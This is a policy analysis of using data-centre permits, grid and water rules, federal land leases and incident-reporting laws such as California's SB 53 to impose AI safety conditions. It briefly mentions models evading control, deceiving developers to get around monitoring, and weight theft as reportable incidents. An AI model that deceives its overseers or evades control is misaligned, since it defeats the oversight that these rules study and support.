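The cut-off equipment in Senate Bill 6 is for grid emergencies, and using it to punish a safety breach would require separate legal authority. Cutting power would also be an incomplete way to stop a dangerous AI, because the model's weights would remain intact on the drives and copies elsewhere would keep running.

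### Federal rules for large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which succeeded the commission in the NAACP case, regulates power transmission between states. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed it to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. FERC has not adopted a national rule. In June 2026, it instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing terms or propose new ones, as FERC announced. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that FERC could still act nationwide because it left the national rulemaking open.

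The order to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., shows why FERC was in a hurry. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and attributed 30 of them to data centres. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) asserts the commission's exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service, and suggests they should finish these studies in 60 to 90 days. It leaves states to decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may make them, and the siting and construction of data centres.

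This division of power limits even ordinary grid conditions. PJM proposed to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new power plants. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The rejected terms at least concerned whether there would be enough electricity. A grid operator that tried to impose a condition on AI models would be in a far weaker position, because FERC's authority covers transmission and the practices that directly affect it, and a model's ability to help make a pathogen affects neither.

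In November, the grid operator PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five operators with sweeping proposals. The terms remain unsettled because other parties have until 15 December to respond, according to a timetable from RMI, an energy research organisation.

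The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory technical standards for the grid, subject to FERC's approval. It has its own reason to worry about data centres, because they can disrupt the grid. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 of them to switch to backup power. The grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, and operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far.

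NERC had promised to file its first standards for such customers by the end of 2026. On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to address the problem (FERC, 2026). *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) explains that FERC supported NERC's work but issued the order because it found the growth of data centres so urgent. The order itself put no duties on data centres (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, 2026). FERC received NERC's proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, had estimated in August that FERC would approve them in early 2027. More technical standards, including one on how data centres must behave during a disturbance, are to follow.

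NERC narrowed its proposals. Its April draft covered sites of 20 megawatts or more that connected at 60 kilovolts and had more than one megawatt of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). By the time the standards passed their final ballot in October, the threshold had risen to 50 megawatts at 100 kilovolts, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). The Midwestern grid operator MISO has proposed a definition that puts computing in a separate category, which would let it aim certain requirements at data centres, according to Howland's *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (2026).

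| Rule | Customers covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 megawatts or more, of any kind | In force |
| AEP Ohio's tariff | New data centres above 25 megawatts | In force |
| FERC's suggested definition for PJM | New commercial or industrial sites with a peak of 50 megawatts or more, connected above 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a power plant | Under review |
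| NERC's standards | Computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above | Awaiting FERC's decision |
| MISO's computing category | Sites above 50 megawatts with at least 25 megawatts of computing equipment | Proposed |

All of these would cover the 300-megawatt project if it drew its power from the high-voltage grid. A regulator could adopt one of the definitions based on computing equipment to decide which sites must report to it. None of them distinguishes a frontier developer from a cryptocurrency mine or a large cloud provider, so a model condition would still need a threshold based on training, like the one in California's SB 53.

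Reliability law offers a basis for a security condition. The Federal Power Act defines reliability standards to include protection against cyberattacks, and NERC already enforces security standards at power plants and control centres. An attacker who took over the power controls of a one-gigawatt data centre could destabilise the grid by switching the load off and on. NERC could plausibly require the data-centre operator to protect those controls, vet the people who have access to them and report attempts to break in. However, the statute covers devices essential to reliable operation of the grid, and a server that stores model weights is not one of them. An operator could meet such a standard and still let a thief copy the weights, although some of the precautions, such as checks on staff, would help protect the weights too.

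### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress has tried to influence the terms that states set. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 before its members left to campaign in autumn 2026. The bill would direct states to consider making large users pay for the grid upgrades they cause. On 17 September, one Democratic senator blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote, saying it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. A procedural vote on 30 September failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 needed, Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reported.

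The dispute was over how binding the bill should be. It would have required state regulators to start considering the standard within a year and finish within two, but would have let them reject it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the bill "toothless" and wanted the law to require data centres to pay. Republicans accused Democrats of denying them a win before an election.

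Jones (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, explains that a similar Senate bill would have amended the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. That law requires state commissions to hold hearings on federal standards and decide whether to adopt them, a method the Supreme Court upheld in 1982. Congress could use the same method to make every state commission consider security standards for large AI data centres. The hearings would produce evidence, oblige utilities to take a position, and carry little political risk. A commission that doubted its authority over computer security could decline to adopt the standards, and many probably would.

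### Ireland's connection policy

Ireland shows how much a national regulator can demand in return for a grid connection. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities published a policy that allows new connections again under strict conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the full capacity it requests, and this equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market. The developer must also arrange for new renewable projects in Ireland to supply 80% of the data centre's annual demand, and has about six years to reach that level.

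Under these terms, the developer of a 300-megawatt site would have to provide 300 megawatts of generation or storage, in effect a power station. No US tariff described here requires as much. The regulator could impose these terms because its purpose includes security of supply and because developers badly wanted to connect.

The policy also became stricter as the regulator drafted it. The February 2025 draft asked for annual reports on renewable energy and emissions, and the regulator added the 80% requirement after consultation. An AI reporting duty might become stricter in a similar way, although the Irish regulator kept to energy throughout. Its policy contains no conditions on AI models or the security of their weights.

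### Water rights, discharge permits and service contracts

Data centres may need three different kinds of permission for water, and only one leaves much room for negotiation.

A water right allows its holder to take water from a river or an aquifer. In the western United States, the state generally grants one to an applicant that can show that unclaimed water is available, that it will put the water to a beneficial use and that it will not harm people with older rights. Many states also apply a public-interest test, but this probably does not cover questions about AI. Idaho's law, for example, requires officials to consider the "local public interest", which the legislature narrowed in 2003 to the interests that people in the affected area have in how a proposed use would affect the public water resource. Under that definition, an official could consider whether a data centre would dry up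 a neighbour's well, but not what its processors compute.

Cooling systems that evaporate water leave behind wastewater containing salts and treatment chemicals. An operator that releases it into a river needs a discharge permit under the federal Clean Water Act, usually from a state agency, while one that uses the city sewer deals with the sewer authority instead. Discharge permits limit pollutants and require monitoring. In *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that these permits cannot simply make the holder responsible for the quality of the river, and that the agency has to specify what the holder must do.

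States have broader powers over projects that need a federal permit and may discharge into protected waters, such as a data centre whose builders must fill wetlands. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets the state certify such a project, with conditions, before the federal permit is issued. The leading case is *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994). A utility district and the city of Tacoma planned a hydroelectric dam on the Dosewallips River, and the state required them to leave enough water in the river for salmon and steelhead trout. The district and the city argued that the state could regulate only the project's discharges, which did not include taking water out of the river. The Supreme Court ruled for the state by seven votes to two, holding that once a project involves a discharge, the state may set conditions on the activity as a whole.

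For a data centre, this could justify a cap on the cooling water it takes from a river, even if the only discharge came from construction work. The Court added that the state's authority "is not unbounded", and that the conditions must serve water-quality standards or another "appropriate requirement of State law". The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 rules limit that last phrase to requirements related to water quality, which would probably exclude an AI safety statute. In January 2026 the agency proposed to narrow the states' powers further.

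A service contract with a city water utility leaves the most room for conditions. As the seller, the city can set terms for how the customer uses the water, and it often has no duty to serve land outside its boundaries. After Tucson's council refused to annex the land for Project Blue in August 2025, it began requiring anyone who expects to use more than 7.4 million gallons of water a month to submit a conservation plan and obtain the council's approval.

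A 300-megawatt site has roughly 230 megawatts for computing hardware. At a typical rate of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour used by that hardware, evaporative cooling would take about 80 million gallons a month at full load, more than ten times Tucson's threshold. A developer can avoid the rule by choosing another kind of cooling. The Lancaster data centre is limited to 20,000 gallons a day, or only about 600,000 a month. After Tucson refused water to Project Blue, its developer switched to air cooling and continued under its agreement with Pima County.

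A water contract is therefore a good place for site conditions, such as limits on use during a drought. A city can require valves that stop contaminated cooling water from flowing back into its pipes, and could add a narrow security condition asking the operator to protect the computers that control the valves. A condition on the AI models would depend on the customer's consent. Where the city has no duty to serve, it could ask a developer to promise model testing in return for water, as it could in a development agreement. Within the city's boundaries, its legal position would be weaker, because courts in some states treat a city that sells water as a public utility and allow it to refuse customers only for reasons connected with the water supply.

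### Air permits and New York's cryptocurrency law

A developer that cannot get enough power from the grid may build its own gas plant, as xAI did in Memphis, and will then need an air permit for much more than backup generators. The Clean Air Act lets the permitting agency add conditions to a major plant's operating permit that are "necessary to assure compliance" with the Act's requirements. Limits on fuel, running hours and emissions clearly qualify. The agency could also require the operator to protect its emissions monitors from tampering, a security condition of sorts, but it could not require the operator to protect AI model weights, because nothing in the Act concerns what a customer does with the electricity.

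New York's legislature nevertheless used air permits to restrict one kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining. Miners had begun to buy old fossil-fuel plants and install their machines beside them. Bitcoin and some other currencies use proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner earns new coins. The competition consumes electricity by design, and a plant that once ran only when the grid needed it could now run all day.

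The governor signed the law in November 2022. For two years, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue a new air permit to a fossil-fuel plant that supplied power directly to proof-of-work mining, or renew an existing permit if the renewal would allow more electricity for mining. These limits did not apply to miners who bought power from the grid or to plants whose owners had already applied for renewal. The law also ordered a study of the industry's environmental effects.

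Greenidge Generation, the best-known of these companies, was in that last group. It had converted a closed coal plant on Seneca Lake to natural gas and started mining bitcoin there. The department refused to renew its air permit in June 2022, five months before the governor signed the new law. The department relied on the state's 2019 climate act, which requires agencies to consider whether their decisions would interfere with the state's limits on greenhouse gases. It found that the plant's emissions would interfere with those limits.

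Greenidge appealed within the department, lost in May 2024 and went to court. That November, a state judge agreed that the department could refuse a permit on climate grounds, but annulled this refusal and sent the case back for more work. A year later, the two sides settled on terms for a new five-year permit that requires the plant to cut its permitted greenhouse-gas emissions by 44% by 2030. Greenidge kept mining throughout the dispute, because state law generally keeps an old permit in force while a timely renewal application is pending.

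New York's law shows that a legislature can define a kind of computing and restrict it through an environmental permit. The state did this years before its broader 2026 moratorium on data centres. But the Greenidge case shows how slowly an agency may enforce a refusal against a plant that is already running. More than three years passed between the refusal and the settlement, which is longer than a frontier model usually stays at the frontier. An agency has more leverage before a plant opens, when delay costs the applicant money and keeps the plant from operating.

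A similar law for AI could pause air permits for fossil-fuel plants that directly power the training of models above a set amount of computing. Proof of work was an easier target because lawmakers objected to its electricity use itself. An air agency could learn little about a model's dangers from its emissions. Two models could take the same electricity to train even if only one could help someone build a biological weapon. The agency would have to apply the same standard to both, and a developer could meet it by installing cleaner turbines or moving to the grid, without testing either model.

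## Conditions in public land leases and capacity awards

An air agency generally has to approve a project that meets the standards it administers, but a landowner can turn a tenant away because it dislikes the tenant's plans. A government that owns the land can therefore ask a frontier developer for things that few permit offices could demand, such as letting public scientists test the developer's models. Once the developer signs the lease, the promise is binding. States and cities that lease their own land have some of the same freedom, because courts give a government more latitude as a market participant than as a regulator.

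A government has more bargaining power when it awards a few scarce sites than when it issues permits. A permit applicant only needs to meet the minimum standard, but a company bidding for a site has to beat its rivals and may offer more than the government would have risked asking for. This works only if the site is worth competing for. Developers can often buy private land instead, so a public site has to offer something extra, such as spare grid capacity or an exemption from local zoning.

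A public landlord still needs legal authority for its leases. The Department of Energy relies mainly on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. A lease condition that exceeded the department's statutory authority could be challenged.

### The competition under Executive Order 14141

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for "frontier AI data centers". It defined these as AI data centres that a developer could use to produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in either performance or the amount of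 computing used to develop it.

This definition moves with the frontier. The 300-megawatt project would have qualified in early 2025. By late 2026 it was too small for a record-setting training run, so its operator could argue that it no longer counted, unless a developer there could match the best models with less computing. A fixed threshold, like the one in California's SB 53, covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper. The order's test avoids that problem but is easier to dispute, because it relies on words like "approximately" and "reasonable". It also depends on what a site could do, so an operator could not escape it by promising to use the site only for running finished models.

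Each department had until 28 February 2025 to look for at least three suitable sites. The departments had to invite bids by 31 March, close the bidding within 30 days and announce winners by 30 June. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) calls the timeline ambitious for projects that often take years to permit.

Bidders had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and propose security measures, including access controls for people and materials. A speculative developer with no named tenant, like Brian O'Neill in Plymouth Township, would have struggled to describe that training.

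The order listed 16 criteria for choosing the winners. They included the bidder's safety and security measures, its ability to carry them out, and whether its management could govern the work soundly. Others covered financing, the skill of its AI scientists, labour standards, neighbours' electricity bills and competition in the AI industry. The order gave the criteria no weights, so a department could have chosen a well-financed bidder with mediocre security.

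### The lease terms on AI

Section 4(h) of the order listed ten terms for the leases. Several dealt with construction dates, clean power, costs and American-made chips, and four directly concerned AI security or safety.

Paragraph (iv) required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and it expressly covered model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards. The paragraph applied to property kept at the site and to anything a company developed or used "in the course of work performed on the site". On a natural reading, it would have protected weights trained on federal land even after the developer copied them to servers elsewhere, which the sample zoning condition could not do.

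Paragraph (v) required the companies that owned or operated a frontier data centre to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the AI Safety Institute, to support joint research and evaluations. These would assess the "national-security or other significant risks" of any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so the order would have made an existing practice a condition of the lease.

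The duty set no standard for a model to pass, and it gave the institute no power to stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly. A company that refused to sign a memorandum of understanding would have broken its lease, but a signed memorandum is often hard to enforce in court. The duty also fell on whoever owned or operated the data centre. If that was a landlord, the institute could have ended up with an evaluation agreement with a party that had no models.

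Paragraph (vi) dealt with investors. Guards and locks do little against an investor who can ask the developer's managers for information. Companies had to report who financed the site and the models running there, to the extent the government needed this to judge national-security risks. Either department could have required a company to limit an investor's involvement because of those risks.

Paragraph (vii) required companies to work with the government on recurring assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. They also had to offer the government those models for national-security work on terms at least as favourable as market rates. The government would thus have assessed a model's dangers while considering whether to buy it, and might have wanted to keep an ability that a safety agency would prefer the developer to remove.

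The departments had to include the ten terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national defence, national security or the public interest, "as appropriate", so they could have avoided all of them. A secretary who believed that model testing would slow American companies could have left out the testing requirement and still complied with the order. Some qualification was needed because a president cannot give an agency leasing powers that Congress has withheld, but these qualifiers went further than that limit required.

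### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 with one sentence in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". That complaint applies much more to the terms on clean power and labour than to those on model weights and evaluations, which the revocation also ended.

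The new order defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference (running finished models) or related work. This is far easier to apply than Biden's definition, and the 300-megawatt project would always meet it. However, it does not distinguish sites that only answer chatbot queries from sites that train frontier models. The order directs agencies to offer federal land for such projects and contains no terms on model evaluations or weights, but it does not stop agencies from writing their own security terms.

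No company appears to have signed a lease on Biden's terms, and the timing makes one very unlikely. Biden left office before any of the order's deadlines. In April 2025, the Energy Department asked industry for information about 16 possible sites, which fell well short of the competition the order required. It first sought bids, for land at Idaho National Laboratory, on 8 September, nearly seven weeks after Trump revoked the order. *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (Department of Energy, 2025) calls this the first such solicitation under Trump. The Air Force did not advertise land on its bases for AI data centres until October.

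Nobody therefore knows whether a frontier developer would have accepted the terms. The voluntary agreements of 2024 suggest that evaluations alone would not have driven bidders away, but the requirement to match a data centre's power use hour by hour with new clean electricity might have.

### What the Energy Department asks for now

*Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (Department of Energy, 2025), for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows what replaced Biden's terms. It offers about 245 acres, part beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and part on the site of a wartime uranium plant. The winning bidder still has to negotiate its lease, so the final terms may differ.

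| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Government-chosen standards that expressly cover model weights | A security plan that the bidder drafts and the department can tighten |
| Model testing | An agreement on evaluations, plus recurring national-security assessments | No duty among the general lease requirements |
| Investors | Reports on funding; limits on investors where national security requires | Majority US ownership and control; reviews of foreign influence throughout the lease |
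| Government use of AI | An offer of the models on terms at least as good as market rates | Optional offers of computing resources |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched to use hour by hour | New generation, with a particular interest in nuclear and geothermal |

The security terms are strict despite the revocation. A bidder must submit a plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The department can review security throughout the lease, demand further precautions and end the lease if a significant risk remains. Few towns could keep changing a permit's terms in this way. The request's description of the plan does not mention model weights, but the department could require the winning bidder to protect them when they refine the plan together.

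The rules on foreign influence are stricter still. A company has 15 business days to correct its disclosures if a change in ownership or control makes them inaccurate. The department can require the company to drop a person or business partner from the project, or it can end the lease. The company cannot appeal the department's findings.

When the department ranks the bids, security counts for less than financial strength and the return to the government, which carry the most weight. The project plan, which contains the security plan, and the project description carry the least. The department can exclude a bidder whose plan poses an unacceptable risk, but a bidder gains little by offering much better security than its rivals. A government that wanted companies to compete on safety would have to give it more weight.

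The department's control over subleases could be the most useful lease term for AI safety. A tenant cannot sublet any of the property without written approval, which the department may withhold for "any justifiable reason". The department could refuse to approve a sublease to a frontier developer that would not let government scientists evaluate its models. This would close the gap in paragraph (v) of Biden's order, because the duty would fall on the company that had the model. The department would first need to adopt such a policy. Even then, a company that merely bought computing time from the operator might argue that it was not a subtenant.

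The power to end a lease is strong in theory, because the tenant would have to clear and restore the site at its own expense, unless the government chose to keep the buildings without paying for them. But the department would be reluctant to use this power against a project it had promoted as a source of jobs and national strength.

### Selections at Savannah River and Paducah

By the summer of 2026, the department had chosen companies for some of its sites. On 20 July, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The project would combine a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear. NNSA (2026) stressed that the choice was not a final lease award.

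Nine days later, the department announced a project costing more than $100 billion at another former uranium plant, in Paducah, Kentucky. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (Department of Energy, 2026) names Brookfield, an investment company, as developer and operator of the 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra as owner of the power plants. It names no frontier AI developer. If one moves in, the lease will affect its models only through any terms that Brookfield passes on or the department attaches to its approval.

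These projects also take decisions away from towns. According to the Oak Ridge request, local zoning does not apply to federal property inside the city, although the department promises to coordinate with local governments. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026) summarises a press report that officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition. If the 300-megawatt project moved to such a site, the town could no longer impose the sample security condition, and only the federal landlord could replace it. State regulators keep some influence, since Kentucky's utility commission must approve Paducah's power agreement.

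Federal land also gives the government limited bargaining power in this case, because bidders know it wants the data centres built quickly. According to Holland & Knight (2025), applicants in Idaho could offer the department computing resources but did not have to. Perkins Coie questioned whether developers would find even the published lease terms commercially acceptable.

### Rationed capacity in Singapore, Britain and the European Union

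Singapore has far more leverage because it is short of both land and power. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and in 2022 invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity. The following year it awarded about 80 megawatts in total, just over a quarter of what the 300-megawatt project would have needed. The winners were Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance.

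Winners had to design data centres that used no more than 1.3 times the electricity their computing hardware needed. The government also judged what each bid would do for Singapore's economy and its position as a regional hub. In a second competition, which opened in December 2025 with at least 200 megawatts on offer, it asked for greater efficiency and for green sources to supply at least half the power. In both rounds, Singapore used the scarcity of data-centre capacity to obtain site conditions and economic benefits. It has handled security mainly through general law, including 2024 amendments to its Cybersecurity Act that cover major cloud and data-centre providers.

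A competition like Singapore's could rank bidders on how well they protect model weights or how much access they give to outside evaluators. A developer that lost could still train its models abroad, so the competition would raise standards only for companies that valued a site in Singapore enough to meet them.

Britain's AI Growth Zones offer help with planning and grid connections. The selection criteria centre on power, land, planning and local benefits, and leave security largely to other rules. In November 2025, ministers introduced a bill that would require large data centres to manage cyber risks and report incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Ministers could make such an agreement a condition of priority grid access, much as Biden's order would have made one a condition of a lease.

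The European Union plans to support AI gigafactories, sites with around 100,000 advanced AI processors each, with public and private money. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, can restrict suppliers on security grounds under its rules. There is less need to make model testing a condition of the awards, because the EU's AI Act already covers it. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, wherever the training takes place.

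### Proposals before Congress

The AI Now Institute would prefer Congress to keep data centres off public land and waters. If that proves impossible, its paper *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that public research institutions own every data centre and use it for public research. The sites would run on renewable energy at all hours, with no diesel backup. They would make payments equal to the local taxes they avoid and report monthly to a federal agency. Any project that drew on local aquifers or regional power lines would need state and local approval, which would restore much of the authority that towns lose when a site is federal.

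Congress could do this because the Constitution's Property Clause gives it broad power over federal land. AI Now points out that the Clean Air Act already subjects federal facilities to state and local rules.

AI Now's proposal would bar frontier developers from owning sites on federal land instead of regulating them there. Both the Paducah and Savannah River projects would fail its energy rules. The closest it comes to a condition on AI models is a ban on research that supports weapons, predictive policing, immigration enforcement and several other purposes. The ban restricts what researchers work on but not what their models can do, so a university could train a model for medical research that also happened to help people make pathogens. The proposal does not require testing for that ability or protecting the model's weights.

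According to KIRO 7's *New legislation would allow data centers on public land* (2026), a Senate bill would instead speed up energy and data-centre projects by narrowing reviews that protect the environment, endangered species and historic sites, and would also reduce the role of tribal nations. Four senators from both parties introduced the bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 30 September 2026, and it reached a procedural vote on 17 November without a committee hearing. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington complained that she had received the text only two days before the vote.

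Narrower reviews would give the government fewer chances to reconsider a project. At Oak Ridge, for example, the department may sign a conditional lease before it finishes its environmental review, then end the lease if it decides not to proceed. But a narrower review would not oblige a federal landlord to accept a tenant or prevent it from asking for model evaluations. Congress could use a bill like this to require security standards and evaluations in every federal lease for a frontier data centre. A later president could not revoke those requirements by executive order, as was possible with the terms in Biden's order.

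## Safety plans and incident reports as permit duties

California, New York and the European Union already require frontier developers by law to give governments some safety reports, regardless of where their data centres are or who owns the land. A local permit could require the company to send the town a copy of each report, or only to prove that it has filed all of them. Local governments have decades of experience with similar duties at refineries, chemical plants and genetics laboratories, although accidents at those facilities usually start on site.

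### What frontier developers must report now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft, and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The company must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside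 a test designed to provoke it.

California's law requires a report of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights from the 300-megawatt site, however, the law would not require a report unless the theft led to an injury.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments aligned some key definitions with those in California's law. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, and was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

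The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay but sets no fixed deadline. The details are in a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that does not sign the code must still report serious incidents under the Act. The code treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, as reportable in itself. Under the code, the developer would therefore have to report the theft at the 300-megawatt site within five days if it sold the model in Europe.

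| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Deadly or injurious weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception by a model | Key definitions close to California's | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| First report due | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, up to 15 for other harms |
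| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that the code also requires a developer to update its report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. California lets a developer amend its report but does not require it to. The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported there, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

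### A copy or a receipt

A permit that copied these duties might require the developer to send the county any incident report about a model it trains or runs at the site, on the same day it files the report with a state or national authority. That would be a model condition, and the county would have to store and understand the report.

Alternatively, an officer of the company could certify each year that it has published its safety framework and filed every report due. The county would hold no sensitive information, but the certificate would show little about safety. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore describe weak safeguards honestly and still certify compliance.

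The certificate would be valuable mainly because of the penalty attached to it. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation, about 0.01 per cent of the cost of a 300-megawatt site. The law sets no fine for a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue of $500 million or less. If filing the reports were a permit condition, a developer that hid an incident could also risk losing its right to use the building.

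California counties probably cannot make AI safety plans and incident reports a condition of data-centre permits, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. By contrast, state law lets local agencies set stricter safety standards for chemical plants than the state's own. Benicia, a refinery town near San Francisco, cites that law in *Chapter 8.55* of its municipal code.

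### Contra Costa's hazard score

Contra Costa County, across the water from Benicia, uses a formula to decide which hazardous projects need a land-use permit. Contra Costa County's *Land Use Permits for Development Projects Involving Hazardous Waste or Hazardous Material* gives it as:

[(T + C + P) × H] + D + A

T stands for transport risk (up to 10 points), C for the type of neighbour (up to 7) and P for the percentage increase in hazardous material at the site (up to 6). H is the hazard category of the material, worth 1, 3 or 5. D is the distance to the nearest neighbour and A is the amount stored, each worth up to 30. A project that scores 80 or more needs a permit. Some projects involving especially dangerous materials need one whatever their score.

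Suppose the 300-megawatt data centre kept enough diesel to run for three days without the grid. At a typical 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, that is about 5,400 tons, which scores 25 points. Delivery by truck through a residential area scores 10, and the store scores 6 because it is new. The nearest homes are 200 feet away, which scores 5 for the type of neighbour and 30 for the distance. Diesel is in the lowest hazard category, which has a multiplier of 1. The total is (10 + 5 + 6) × 1 + 30 + 25 = 76, so the fuel would not require a permit, but the county would have to advertise that decision so that residents could appeal. The same tanks full of petrol, which is in the middle category, would score 118. With two days of diesel, about 3,600 tons, the project would be exempt.

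A developer can work out its score before it buys the land, and a planner can check it with a map and an inventory. An AI version could measure training compute instead of tons, much as SB 53's threshold does. But distance can account for 30 of the 80 points, and the formula excludes anyone more than three miles away. The danger from a stolen or misused model does not decrease with distance, so an AI score would have to leave out distance, which helps justify local control of chemicals.

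### Safety plans and the accident record

A permit of this kind applies only to new projects. Contra Costa County's supervisors adopted the Industrial Safety Ordinance in December 1998, after a series of accidents at existing plants in the 1990s. The county's *Risk Management* sets out the ordinance's requirements, which apply to refineries and chemical plants whether or not they need a new permit, though a county could write similar duties into a permit.

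Each plant must submit a safety plan and update it every three years. County engineers check that the plan is complete, hold a public meeting and take comments for 45 days. They audit the plant at least every three years. They can enter any part of it that the ordinance covers, and can order changes. The company or any member of the public can appeal to the supervisors. After a major accident, the company must find the root cause and send the county its analysis within 30 days of completing it. The county can also do its own investigation.

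Two requirements are especially relevant to AI. Since 2006, the ordinance has made plants assess their security and vulnerability at least every five years, which is a local precedent for requiring a private company to plan against attackers. A plant must also adopt safer designs where feasible, and cannot reject one solely because it would cost more or reduce profits.

Severe accidents appear to have become much rarer once plants had to file safety plans. The county's most severe grade covers accidents that cause deaths, serious injuries or major damage. Slides by Cheung (2021), who supervised the county's accident-prevention engineers, show eight such accidents from 1992 to 1999 at plants covered by the ordinance or by the city of Richmond's matching one. They show only one from 2000, when the first safety plans were due, to 2020. At the old rate there would have been 21, so chance is a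 poor explanation for the drop. The count stops in 2020, and the US Chemical Safety Board's *Marathon Martinez Renewable Fuels Fire* covers a 2023 fire that seriously injured a worker at another of the covered plants.

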